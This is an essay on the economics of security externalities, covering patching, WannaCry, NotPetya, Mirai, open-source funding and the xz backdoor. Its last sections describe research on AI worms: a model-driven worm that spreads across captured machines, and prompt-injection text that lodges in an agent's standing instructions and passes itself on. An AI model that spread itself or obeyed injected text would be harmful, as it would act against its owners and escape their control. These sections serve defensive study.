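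In Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches*, Tunca explains that a fee on free software drives away the people who care least about it, who are also the least likely to patch. He advises companies that sell software to make patches easier to install and more reliable. August, Dao and Kim's *Market Segmentation and Software Security* proposes charging users for the right to decide when to patch and giving a discount to those who accept automatic updates. A hospital that needed to test each patch on its equipment could pay to choose when to install it, while most households would presumably take the discount.

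Patching seems to have become faster. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), cites data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took around 100 days to patch. In 2021, owners patched 80 percent of vulnerable Exchange email servers within ten days. But attackers were already breaking into those servers, so the owners had more reason than usual to hurry.

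### WannaCry

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom to unlock them. It infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. The outbreak followed a series of decisions by people who mostly didn't bear the damage.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used an exploit called EternalBlue for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. EternalBlue relied on a flaw in Windows network file sharing, which WannaCry later used too. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but one former employee described the intelligence it produced as "unreal". In 2001, Anderson had imagined almost exactly this choice between reporting a flaw and exploiting it.

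In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The government decided only then to warn Microsoft and the other affected companies because, according to a former official, the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

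The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry* argues that earlier disclosure would have made little difference, because no amount of warning would have made hospitals patch promptly or abandon Windows XP. That is probably too strong, since many organisations would have patched or replaced their computers over five years. Once Microsoft had fixed the flaw, the NSA would also have had less reason to keep improving its exploit, which even a novice could use by the time the Shadow Brokers published it.

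Microsoft also made a questionable decision about Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting in 2014 but still patched for organisations that paid for special support. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) found from the files' digital signatures that Microsoft had built the XP patch in February. Microsoft apparently gave the patch only to paying customers until the day of the attack, then released it to everyone.

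Britain's National Health Service (NHS) agreed to pay $200 per computer for the first year of special support, $400 for the second and $800 for the third, but the government cancelled the contract after one year. Some customers paid up to $1,000 per device, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2017). Microsoft said it would rather customers upgraded, according to The Jakarta Post's *Microsoft withheld update that could have slowed WannaCry* (2017).

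Giving away a patch that already existed would have cost Microsoft little directly, but it would have reduced what customers were willing to pay for support and given them less reason to buy a newer version of Windows. The high price of support may therefore have led some customers to switch to safer systems while leaving others exposed.

*Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, rather than XP. Their owners could have installed the March patch for free. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told them to on March 17 and again on April 28.

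WannaCry infected 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts were not counted as infected but reported disruption, in some cases because they shared data or systems with an infected trust. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. At least 139 patients had an urgent cancer referral cancelled.

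An NHS trust that counted only its own losses should still have patched, since losing its computers for days would cost it far more than installing an update. Practical obstacles explain some of the delay. About 5 percent of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, including some scanners that only their manufacturers could update, and the manufacturers often provided poor support. Some trusts had merged and found it hard to combine many versions of Windows. But trusts could have isolated the old machines from the network, and a properly managed firewall would have protected even unpatched computers.

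The health service also had nobody who could force a trust to act. NHS Digital inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none passed, but it couldn't order them to fix anything. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice. The National Audit Office found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, though inspectors hadn't looked at how leaders handled cybersecurity.

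WannaCry checked whether a particular web address existed before encrypting a machine's files, and stopped if it did. An outside security researcher found the address in the code and registered it for a small fee, which sharply slowed the outbreak. This was a best-shot task in Varian's sense, because one person's effort was enough to benefit everybody.

### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on June 27, 2017, more than three months after the patch and six weeks after WannaCry had shown the danger of not installing it. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) records that the US government attributed the attack to the Russian military. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files. Its makers aimed it at Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred.

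NotPetya also used EternalBlue, but patching wasn't enough to stop it. ISACA's *Petya/NotPetya* explains that the worm could also spread through an organisation's internal network to patched computers, using ordinary Windows administration tools. An office with 999 patched machines could lose many of them because of the one it had missed. A patch therefore didn't fully protect the computer it was installed on, whose safety also depended on its neighbours, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model. NotPetya got into the shipping company Maersk through Ukrainian software installed on a single computer, and spread so widely that a crucial backup server survived only in Ghana, thanks to a chance power cut.

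Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, measured how far losses from NotPetya spread beyond the companies it infected. Eight firms outside Ukraine, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx, reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. The researchers compared these firms' customers with similar companies that had other suppliers, and estimated that the customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

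The infected firms therefore bore about a fifth of the measured loss, the same share as the firm in the earlier example that refused a worthwhile $5 million fix. The infected firms' true share may have been somewhat larger, because some of their customers' lost business probably went to rivals and so wasn't a loss to society. Some of the infected firms also expected insurance to pay, which led to long disputes with their insurers.

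### What the two worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure rests mainly on Crosignani and colleagues' total of $9.1 billion. Including Ukraine would raise it to roughly $17 billion. A Ukrainian minister claimed that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 percent of its annual output, and a cruder method based on that claim gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

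They estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion, but have little confidence in this number, which they got by scaling up a published estimate that English hospitals lost about £6 million. Using NotPetya's cost of about $17,000 per infected machine gives $4 billion, which they treat as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each computer.

WannaCry could have been much worse without its off switch, and so could NotPetya if its makers had designed it to spread everywhere. Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of estimating the damage such versions could have done in 2017.

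| Method | Worldwide damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders' responses and the falling number of clean machines |
| Every country loses the same share of output as Ukraine | $408 billion | Depends on the minister's unverified claim |
| Every country loses the same share of computers as Ukraine | $25 billion | Counts only the cost of replacing them |
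| Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | Doesn't fully explain its calculations, and assumes the worm arrives by email |

The damage estimate is about $100 billion. Damage probably doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close, so losing the rest adds less. Security has also improved since 2017, so the estimated range for a major worm today is $10 billion to $150 billion.

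These figures are rough, but the older ones are less reliable. Published estimates put the damage from the email worms SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004) at $65 billion and $67 billion, but Halstead and Righetti found no calculations behind them. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the largest figures came from mi2g, a security company with a commercial reason to attract attention. In its data, damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses reported in a survey of American organisations grew by a factor of only 1.6. Halstead and Righetti wouldn't be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

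### Organisations that attackers used to ignore

Many organisations still patch slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. The paper calls slow patchers "trailing-edge organizations" and suggests that their neglect may have been a reasonable bet, because breaking into a company has taken skilled labour and there are far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals.

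AI makes leaving patches uninstalled riskier by reducing the labour an attack requires. A criminal won't spend $5,000 of effort on a small firm that is likely to yield $2,000, but he will if AI cuts the cost to $500. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm's expected loss depends partly on the chance that anyone attacks it. If that chance rises from 1 percent to 20 percent, the expected loss is twenty times as high, even though nothing about the firm has changed. AI also helps attackers develop exploits sooner, so a firm that patches at its old pace is exposed for longer.

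Such a firm should eventually spend more as its own losses rise. Murphy and Stone expect this to happen mostly after attacks have done substantial damage. They infer their explanation for past neglect from how firms behave, but poor management could produce the same behavior. The explanation also fits targeted break-ins better than worms. Code Red and Slammer picked addresses at random, so being too small to interest a criminal offered little protection from them.

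### Devices whose owners lose almost nothing

The owner of a hijacked camera may never notice the infection, whereas a hospital that neglects its computers suffers when a worm infects them. In 2016 a worm called Mirai spread through internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Manos Antonakakis and colleagues counted nearly 65,000 infected devices in the first 20 hours and about 600,000 at the peak.

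Mirai's operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. In September 2016 they knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's site offline. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that directs internet users to the right servers, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. The cameras mostly kept working. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later estimated that the attack on Krebs had cost the devices' owners $13.50 each in electricity and data. Owners who paid a flat rate for their internet connection would have lost less.

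In August and Tunca's model, the people who don't patch are those with the least to lose, and camera owners are an extreme case. A rebate would help little if the owner didn't know the camera needed an update, or if its maker had never written one.

The maker of a cheap camera has little reason to make it more secure. Suppose it earns $2 on each camera, and giving every camera its own password and five years of updates would cost $1. Doing so would halve its profit, and shoppers couldn't see the difference. Customers knew that Microsoft had made the faulty software behind the Code Red outbreak, but few people who couldn't reach Twitter during the October 2016 attack could have named the brand of any camera involved. One Chinese manufacturer, Xiongmai, recalled some cameras sold in the United States after reports linked it to the attack. But it also sold components to other brands, whose customers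 would have had trouble telling that Xiongmai had made the parts. Britain has since banned shared default passwords on consumer devices.

Device botnets have grown much larger since then. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare measured an attack of 29.7 terabits per second from Aisuru, a botnet built partly on Mirai's published code. That was nearly 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs. Cloudflare estimated that Aisuru controlled between one and four million devices.

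In January 2026 the security firm Synthient reported that a related botnet, Kimwolf, had infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap television boxes. Some of these boxes came with preinstalled software that rented out the owner's internet connection to strangers. Someone in the supply chain may therefore profit from the weakness, which gives them even less reason to fix it than if they simply lost nothing by it.

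### Internet providers that clean up after their customers

An internet provider can disconnect a camera that it neither made nor owns. For *Economics of Malware*, a study for the OECD, van Eeten and Bauer (2008) interviewed 57 professionals at internet providers, banks, software companies and other organisations to learn why they did or didn't act against malicious software. They found that some providers cleaned up infected machines because the infections cost the providers money too.

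Infected customers call their provider's support line, and answering calls is expensive. Other networks may also respond to spam by blacklisting a block of the provider's addresses. Customers with clean machines then find their email blocked, and they call too. The provider therefore bears part of the cost of this externality, and it can save money by isolating infected machines early, which also protects people who aren't its customers.

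The incentive is limited, however. Providers act only as far as infections hurt them, and van Eeten and Bauer's interviewees suggested that providers receive complaints about only a fraction of the infected machines on their networks. A camera that occasionally floods a website but sends no spam may never get its provider blacklisted. Very large attacks can hurt providers more directly. Krebs reported in October 2025 that much of the Aisuru botnet's traffic came from customers of big American providers, and that the outgoing floods slowed service for other customers.

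Several governments have tried to add to these incentives by setting up national centres that help providers and customers remove infections. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), by Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten, compared how quickly countries got rid of Conficker over six years. Countries with national centres did no better than expected given other differences between countries, such as how much unlicensed software people used. Conficker was a hard test because it did little harm to its hosts, but some of the centres had set out to remove it.

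How providers use the information seems to matter more. Orçun Çetin and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with a Dutch provider and 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider quarantined some customers, who could then reach only a page explaining how to fix the problem. Within 14 days, 92 percent of them had removed the infection. Customers who received only an email did no better than those who heard nothing.

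Even without a warning, 58 to 74 percent of infections disappeared, probably in part because restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory. Quarantine cleaned up an additional 18 to 34 percent of the devices, and few became infected again. But quarantine also cuts off paying customers, who may call to complain, while an email costs the provider almost nothing.

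## Why shared open-source components are underfunded

Unlike a camera maker, the people who write much of the software inside commercial products have no paying customers. Their work is open source, which means anyone may read, use and change the code for free. A bank's website, a phone and a hospital scanner can all contain the same small component, and the person who repairs it for all of them may do so in the evenings, after another job.

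Suppose 5,000 firms use a component, and a security review costing $100,000 would save each of them $400 on average. The review is worth $2 million, twenty times its cost. If every firm paid $20, the average firm would gain $380. But an average firm that pays nothing still saves $400 as long as the others pay, and one that pays for the whole review alone loses $99,600. The review can still happen if one user would save more than it costs. A cloud company that would save $150,000 has reason to pay for all of it, and the other firms then benefit for free, as in Varian's best-shot case.

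A company must know that it depends on a component before it has a reason to fund it. Developers build programs from packages that contain other packages, so a company may run code that none of its staff chose. Even a company with a complete list may depend on thousands of components without knowing which one has a serious flaw. Reviewing 1,000 of them at $100,000 each would cost $100 million.

Donating also gives a company little control over the work. Ralph Goers wrote the first versions of Log4j 2, a component that programs use to record what they do. In *Become a sponsor to Ralph Goers*, he tells potential donors that he has a full-time job and typically works on whatever interests him most. A company that wants something specific can hire a maintainer on contract, but that money doesn't fund the code's general upkeep.

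### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. Heartbleed wasn't a worm, but it drew attention to how few people maintained software that much of the internet relied on.

OpenSSL had 11 developers, only one of them full-time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would pay a good programmer for about 20 hours a year to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

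The foundation also earned money from consulting, at $250 an hour. Its fundraiser, Steve Marquess, wrote in an essay that Zeus News reproduced that annual revenue had never reached $1 million, and that the foundation had about $100,000 of signed contracts nobody had time to carry out. With few exceptions, customers paid for particular features or certifications, not for code review or security improvements. The US Defense Department had supported OpenSSL for a decade, but the money went to a government certification that, in Marquess's view, did not improve the software's quality.

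Marquess accused large companies of building OpenSSL into products they sold, asking its developers for free advice and giving nothing back. He was also asking those companies for money, so he had a reason to put the case strongly. But the contracts support a narrower claim, that companies paid for work they needed themselves and left the shared maintenance to others.

In the week after the news broke, about 200 people donated a total of $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded by technology companies, then created the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support neglected projects. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for three years. xstore's *Heartbleed finally results in some resources for OpenSSL* (2014) put the total at about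 $4 million. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a Microsoft engineer, each company's annual pledge would pay for half an engineer.

Even this small sum made a difference. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that by March 2015 OpenSSL had four full-time workers, two of them on three-year fellowships from the Linux Foundation. Marquess partly credited the extra staff for a run of security fixes that spring, though more outsiders were also looking for flaws. In 2020 the Linux Foundation folded the initiative into a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation, so organised funding continued after the crisis.

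Some of OpenSSL's users were still dissatisfied after the project received the money. The maintainers of a popular Python encryption library later announced that they would move away from OpenSSL for new features, and explained why on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

Heartbleed might have gone unnoticed even with more funding. The OpenSSL team reviewed the faulty code before accepting it, and anyone could read it for the next two years. Multinational companies and government agencies used it without reporting the flaw. Google eventually found it, and the security company Codenomicon found it independently soon afterwards. Many organisations could have afforded to find Heartbleed earlier, but each could reasonably assume that someone else had checked the code.

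### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a certain piece of text. Thousands of software packages included Log4j, and a worm could have used the flaw to spread quickly. Log4j's volunteer maintainers had accepted the faulty feature from a user in 2013.

Log4j belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Apache Log4j's *Log4j Support* states that nobody was directly paid to work on Apache's logging projects. Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, recalled in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* that some of the volunteers stopped sleeping while they worked on the fix.

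The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) concluded that someone with the right security experience could have found the flaw in a focused review in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j had no resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that automated testing would have missed the flaw.

Nobody had a list of Log4j's users. Some organisations kept lists of the components in their software, but none that the Board spoke to had managed to use them to find Log4j. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $3.3 million, nearly as much as the Core Infrastructure Initiative planned to spend on all its projects over three years.

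The department would still have needed remarkable foresight to pay for a review of Log4j in 2013, because it couldn't have known which of its many components would fail. A fund shared by many users relies less on foresight. If it pays for reviews of hundreds of components, it is more likely to include the dangerous one, and every contributor benefits wherever the flaw turns up.

Log4Shell did less damage than many experts had feared. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant Log4Shell attacks on critical infrastructure, though many organisations didn't collect or report such information. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

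Figures from Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing components, support that prediction. In 2022, 40 percent of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. By late 2024, Sonatype put the share at 13 percent. It was still about 13 percent in 2025, about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. Download counts don't show how many machines are exposed, because automated systems download the same version repeatedly. Still, a safe version had been available for free for almost four years, so giving the maintainers more money would have done little for these users.

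The maintainers disagreed about whether money would have prevented the flaw. In The Record's interview *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, Grobmeier said that a better-funded team wouldn't necessarily have caught the flaw, and that he would rather see companies that use Log4j help develop it. Another Log4j developer, whose sponsorship page appears on ecosyste.ms, wrote that paying for deeper security audits might have exposed the flaw much sooner. The Board's finding reconciles the two views fairly well. Paying the same volunteers for more hours might have produced more features, but a specialist hired to look for flaws would have had a real chance of finding this one.

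When Grobmeier later had funds to pay the team's volunteers, many declined because of the tax consequences or because they already had jobs.

Goers had three sponsors before the crisis and 58 soon afterwards, most of them individuals, according to iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation*. His page later listed 12. More substantial support came from the German government's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began paying for work by three of the maintainers in December 2023, two years after the flaw, as Apache Log4j's *Receiving Support from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2023) announced.

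In February 2022, two technology companies gave $5 million to start Alpha-Omega, a project to find and fix flaws in open-source software. One of its aims was to search 10,000 widely used projects. The money would have come to $500 per project if spread evenly across them.

### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were mistakes, but in 2024 an attacker deliberately planted a flaw in xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. The attacker took advantage of the exhaustion of its maintainer, Lasse Collin, who had looked after it for years in his own time.

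*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from emails and code changes. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. The next spring, other accounts, probably fakes created to put pressure on Collin, complained that he was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". He added that Tan had been helping and might take on a bigger role.

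By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and Tan first published a release in March 2023. In February 2024, Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux machines without logging in. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March. Only the attacker could use the backdoor, so it wasn't a worm, but it could have given one a starting point on a vast number of machines.

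Paying Collin would have made this attack harder, though it might not have prevented it. The complaints worked because Collin had too little time and nobody to share the work with. Tan also put part of the backdoor in a file that was in the published release but not in the public copy of the code, and a second experienced maintainer with paid hours might have compared the two. But LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* points out that paid and unstressed maintainers also welcome help from strangers, and that a patient attacker has a good chance of winning their trust. The attacker could also have picked another project.

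Freund found the backdoor partly by luck, while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. He also had the skill to follow up on a small oddity, and a large company paid his salary.

### Whether firms really free ride

Large companies contribute more to open source than Marquess's complaint suggests. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard, surveyed about 500 organisations and estimated that organisations worldwide put $7.7 billion a year into open source. About 86 percent of this was employees' and contractors' working time, and the rest was money. The estimate is probably too high, because organisations that contribute are more likely to answer such a survey.

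*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source software from scratch would cost about $4 billion, or $8.8 trillion if every firm that uses it had to write its own copy.

The gap between the $8.8 trillion benefit and what firms pay is weak evidence of underinvestment, although people who accuse firms of free riding often cite it. Most of the benefit is inframarginal in Dourado's sense, meaning that firms would have it whether or not they spent a little more. The $7.7 billion a year might even look generous, since it is nearly twice the estimated cost of writing the software once.

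Companies have business reasons to fund some open-source projects. Paid employees write more than four fifths of the changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A company that adapts Linux to its own servers has reason to share its changes, because otherwise its engineers must redo them for each new version. Companies also want to influence a project's direction and to hire people who know it well. In an earlier study, Nagle found that firms that contributed to open source gained up to twice as much productivity from using it as firms that didn't, apparently because their staff learned from the work.

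These motives all favour large projects that a company is actively changing. They do much less for a small component that already works, such as xz, where the only job left is to keep it safe for everyone. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, 60 percent of maintainers said they were unpaid. Firms therefore free ride mainly on upkeep and security review, and mostly for components they have no reason to modify. (Some AI developers have recently begun paying for this kind of work, for reasons of their own.)

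### Worms in the npm registry

A shortage of money explains much less about the worms that have spread through npm since September 2025. npm is the world's largest software package registry, where developers publish JavaScript components and download other people's. Microsoft owns npm through its subsidiary GitHub.

The first of these worms, Shai-Hulud, ran when a developer installed an infected package. It searched the developer's machine for a token, a stored key that lets its holder publish packages, and then added itself to the other packages that the token could publish. Anyone who installed those could spread the worm further. It didn't need a flaw in any of these packages, because the registry accepted any upload with a valid token.

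SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counted 195 infected packages, across more than 500 versions, from dozens of maintainers' accounts. GitHub reported removing more than 500 packages, probably counting each version separately. A second wave in November infected 796 packages, which together had over 20 million downloads a week, according to a count by the security firm Datadog cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The malware in this wave could also destroy the files in a user's home directory if it failed to spread or steal anything, though there is no evidence that it did so on every machine.

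In February 2026, an imitator used two of its own accounts to publish 19 malicious packages with names similar to those of popular tools, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). The original worm returned in May. On May 19, attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages within an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. Someone had put the worm's source code online a week earlier, so other criminals could adapt it.

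One variant, Chaindrop, started in August from a single maintainer's account and reached 444 packages. Together, these packages had more than two billion downloads a month, according to IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’*. Such figures measure the packages' normal popularity. The number of people who downloaded an infected version is usually unknown but must be far smaller, because most infected versions were available only briefly.

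Some of the protection against the first worm, Shai-Hulud, already existed when it appeared. With a method called trusted publishing, a project's automated release system proves its identity each time it publishes, so it doesn't need to store a long-lived token that a worm could steal. PyPI, the registry for the Python language, introduced it in April 2023. npm added it as an option in July 2025, two months before the worm. GitHub acknowledged in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it had meant to let adoption "grow organically".

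After the first worm, GitHub said it would abolish the old long-lived tokens and limit new publishing tokens to seven days. It also planned staged publishing, which holds each new release until an owner approves it with a second proof of identity. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) acknowledges that users had been requesting staged publishing for years. The feature arrived in May 2026.

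| Protection | Introduced | Automatic or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | July 2025 | Optional |
| Staged publishing | May 2026 | Optional |
| 72-hour publishing freeze after an important account changes its email address or uses a recovery code | June 2026 | Automatic |
| Blocking of scripts that run when a package is installed | npm version 12, announced in June 2026 | On by default |
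| Three-day wait before GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, proposes a new release | July 2026 | On by default, except for security fixes |

GitHub had reasons for moving slowly. Volunteers must change how they work whenever the rules change, and some popular packages need install scripts to function. Gooding (2026) reported in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* that the end of the old tokens disrupted many maintainers' work. Stricter scanning can also block legitimate packages. As GitHub pointed out in another post, developers publish over 30,000 packages a day, so wrongly blocking even 1 percent would hold up some 300 legitimate ones. But scanning also misses malicious releases. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four releases got through in September 2026 with a version of the worm that researchers had already documented.

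Maintainers decide whether to use optional protections, and they put in the time while users get most of the benefit. A maintainer with 100 packages who updates each one monthly would have to approve 1,200 releases a year, which at one minute each is 20 hours of unpaid work. Chaindrop was still publishing with stolen tokens three months after staged publishing became available, so many of the affected packages probably weren't using it.

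GitHub, which owns the npm registry, can change the default for everyone, as Microsoft did when it turned on the Windows firewall in 2004. Both companies had a useful protection available before a major outbreak but made safer settings standard only afterwards. GitHub's own losses from an infected package are also limited, because npm is free for public packages and developers can't easily move the whole JavaScript ecosystem elsewhere.

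Making trusted publishing compulsory wouldn't have stopped every wave. On May 11, 2026, attackers tampered with the automated release process of TanStack, a popular set of web development tools. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* explains that the attack didn't begin with a stolen token, and that the infected versions passed the check meant to prove a package's origin. The following month, GitHub restricted the feature the attackers had abused. Staged publishing could have let a TanStack maintainer stop the release, but only if they had noticed something wrong.

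The three-day wait protects users without requiring any work from maintainers, but it works only if someone examines new releases in the meantime. Otherwise, if everyone waited, a worm would spread three days later. Security companies such as Socket and Aikido examine releases because they sell protection based on what they find, and users who aren't their customers also benefit when npm removes the packages they report.

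## Who could stop a worm that uses AI

The writers of the npm worms chose in advance how they would spread, and GitHub could slow those worms by changing its own rules. In 2026 researchers tested worms that instead use an AI model to examine each machine and work out a way in. No single company could stop all of these worms, because some would depend on an AI company's service, while others run on hijacked machines or consist only of text that one AI program sends to another.

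### Worms that run a model on captured machines

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses one and released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it can install the model there. Captured machines without a suitable GPU send their queries to machines that have the model.

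The researchers ran 15 trials of seven days each and gave the worm no help after launching it. On average, it gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4.

Individual attacks often failed. The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82 percent of attempts but gained administrator access in only 44 percent, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. But a machine that survived one attempt soon faced another, often from a different copy. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance, four attempts would succeed at least once 90 percent of the time. (The machines actually varied a lot in difficulty.)

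Installing one patch everywhere would have stopped Code Red, but no single patch would stop this worm, because the 33 machines had many different weaknesses. Some were factory-set passwords and careless settings, which no patch fixes. The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. Three extra machines had such flaws, published in April and May 2026, and the worm used the published information to take full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

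An owner therefore gains less from fixing a single flaw. Suppose a machine has three flaws, the worm has a 50 percent chance of succeeding with each, and an infection costs the owner $1,000. Fixing one flaw reduces the expected loss by $125, fixing a second by another $250, and fixing the third by $500. If each fix costs $200, an owner who makes only one loses money, although all three cost $600 and save $875. An owner who doubts that he can find every flaw therefore has little reason to start. Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, but in this example each fix saves more than the one before.

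Owners with little to lose have even less reason to secure their computers. In an interview in The Standard, Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the research, gave the examples of a corner coffee shop and a rarely used laptop in someone's basement. An AI worm can use either as a base for attacking more valuable targets, so most of the harm falls on others, as it did with the cameras that Mirai infected.

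A company that sells access to a model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. These measures don't affect a copy that runs on a stolen machine. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls of this kind wouldn't stop their worm from spreading. The developer of an open-weight model can act only before it publishes the weights. Training the model to refuse helps little, because anyone who has the weights can remove that training. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that practically any method found through an internet search will remove it.

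That leaves the owners of the machines and the people who run their networks. The trials probably made stopping the worm look harder than it is. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, none ran defensive software, and each could reach all the others. A company that divides its network into separate parts would give the worm fewer targets. In the main trials, the researchers also ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm didn't have to install it. When they tested installation separately, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

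The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, compared with minutes for Slammer. Money spent after an outbreak begins could therefore still prevent infections, at least until better models and chips make the worm faster.

The worm needs GPUs, so defenders could start with the machines that have them. Only five of the 33 machines in the trials counted as GPU machines. Heal and Kunreuther recommended first persuading whoever does the most harm to others, which here would mean the owners of GPUs. These owners also have their own reason to act, since computing time on GPUs is expensive. But protecting only those five machines wouldn't have been enough, because a worm can use GPUs it has captured on other networks, and the trials assumed it had already done so at the start.

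### Text that spreads between AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Some people leave agents running all day in chat channels, where they read messages from strangers and other agents. A malicious message can cause an agent to add the message to its own standing instructions and send it on. This kind of worm doesn't need a stolen password or a conventional software bug.

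*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-spreading text on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent reloads its standing instructions whenever it starts, and it can't reliably distinguish its owner's wishes from a stranger's. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials with five AI models. A trial counted as a success only if the text got into the agent's instructions, made the agent carry out an unwanted task after a restart, and led it to pass the text on.

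The attack's success rate ranged from 40 to 84 percent depending on the model, so model developers have some influence over the outcome. The most successful delivery method, at 82 percent, was an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, which scans add-ons for malware but doesn't require anyone to review them.

Zhang and colleagues then tried several defences with four of the models. General written warnings in the agent's instructions lowered the success rate from 65 to 55 percent, and the most specific warning they found in public use lowered it to 37 percent. Restricting the commands an agent could run blocked the unwanted tasks, but the text still spread in 70 percent of trials, and the agents' owners might not notice.

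Only isolation stopped the attack completely. With this setting, an agent works inside a temporary container, and OpenClaw discards any changes to its files when the session ends, so the malicious text never reaches the real instructions.

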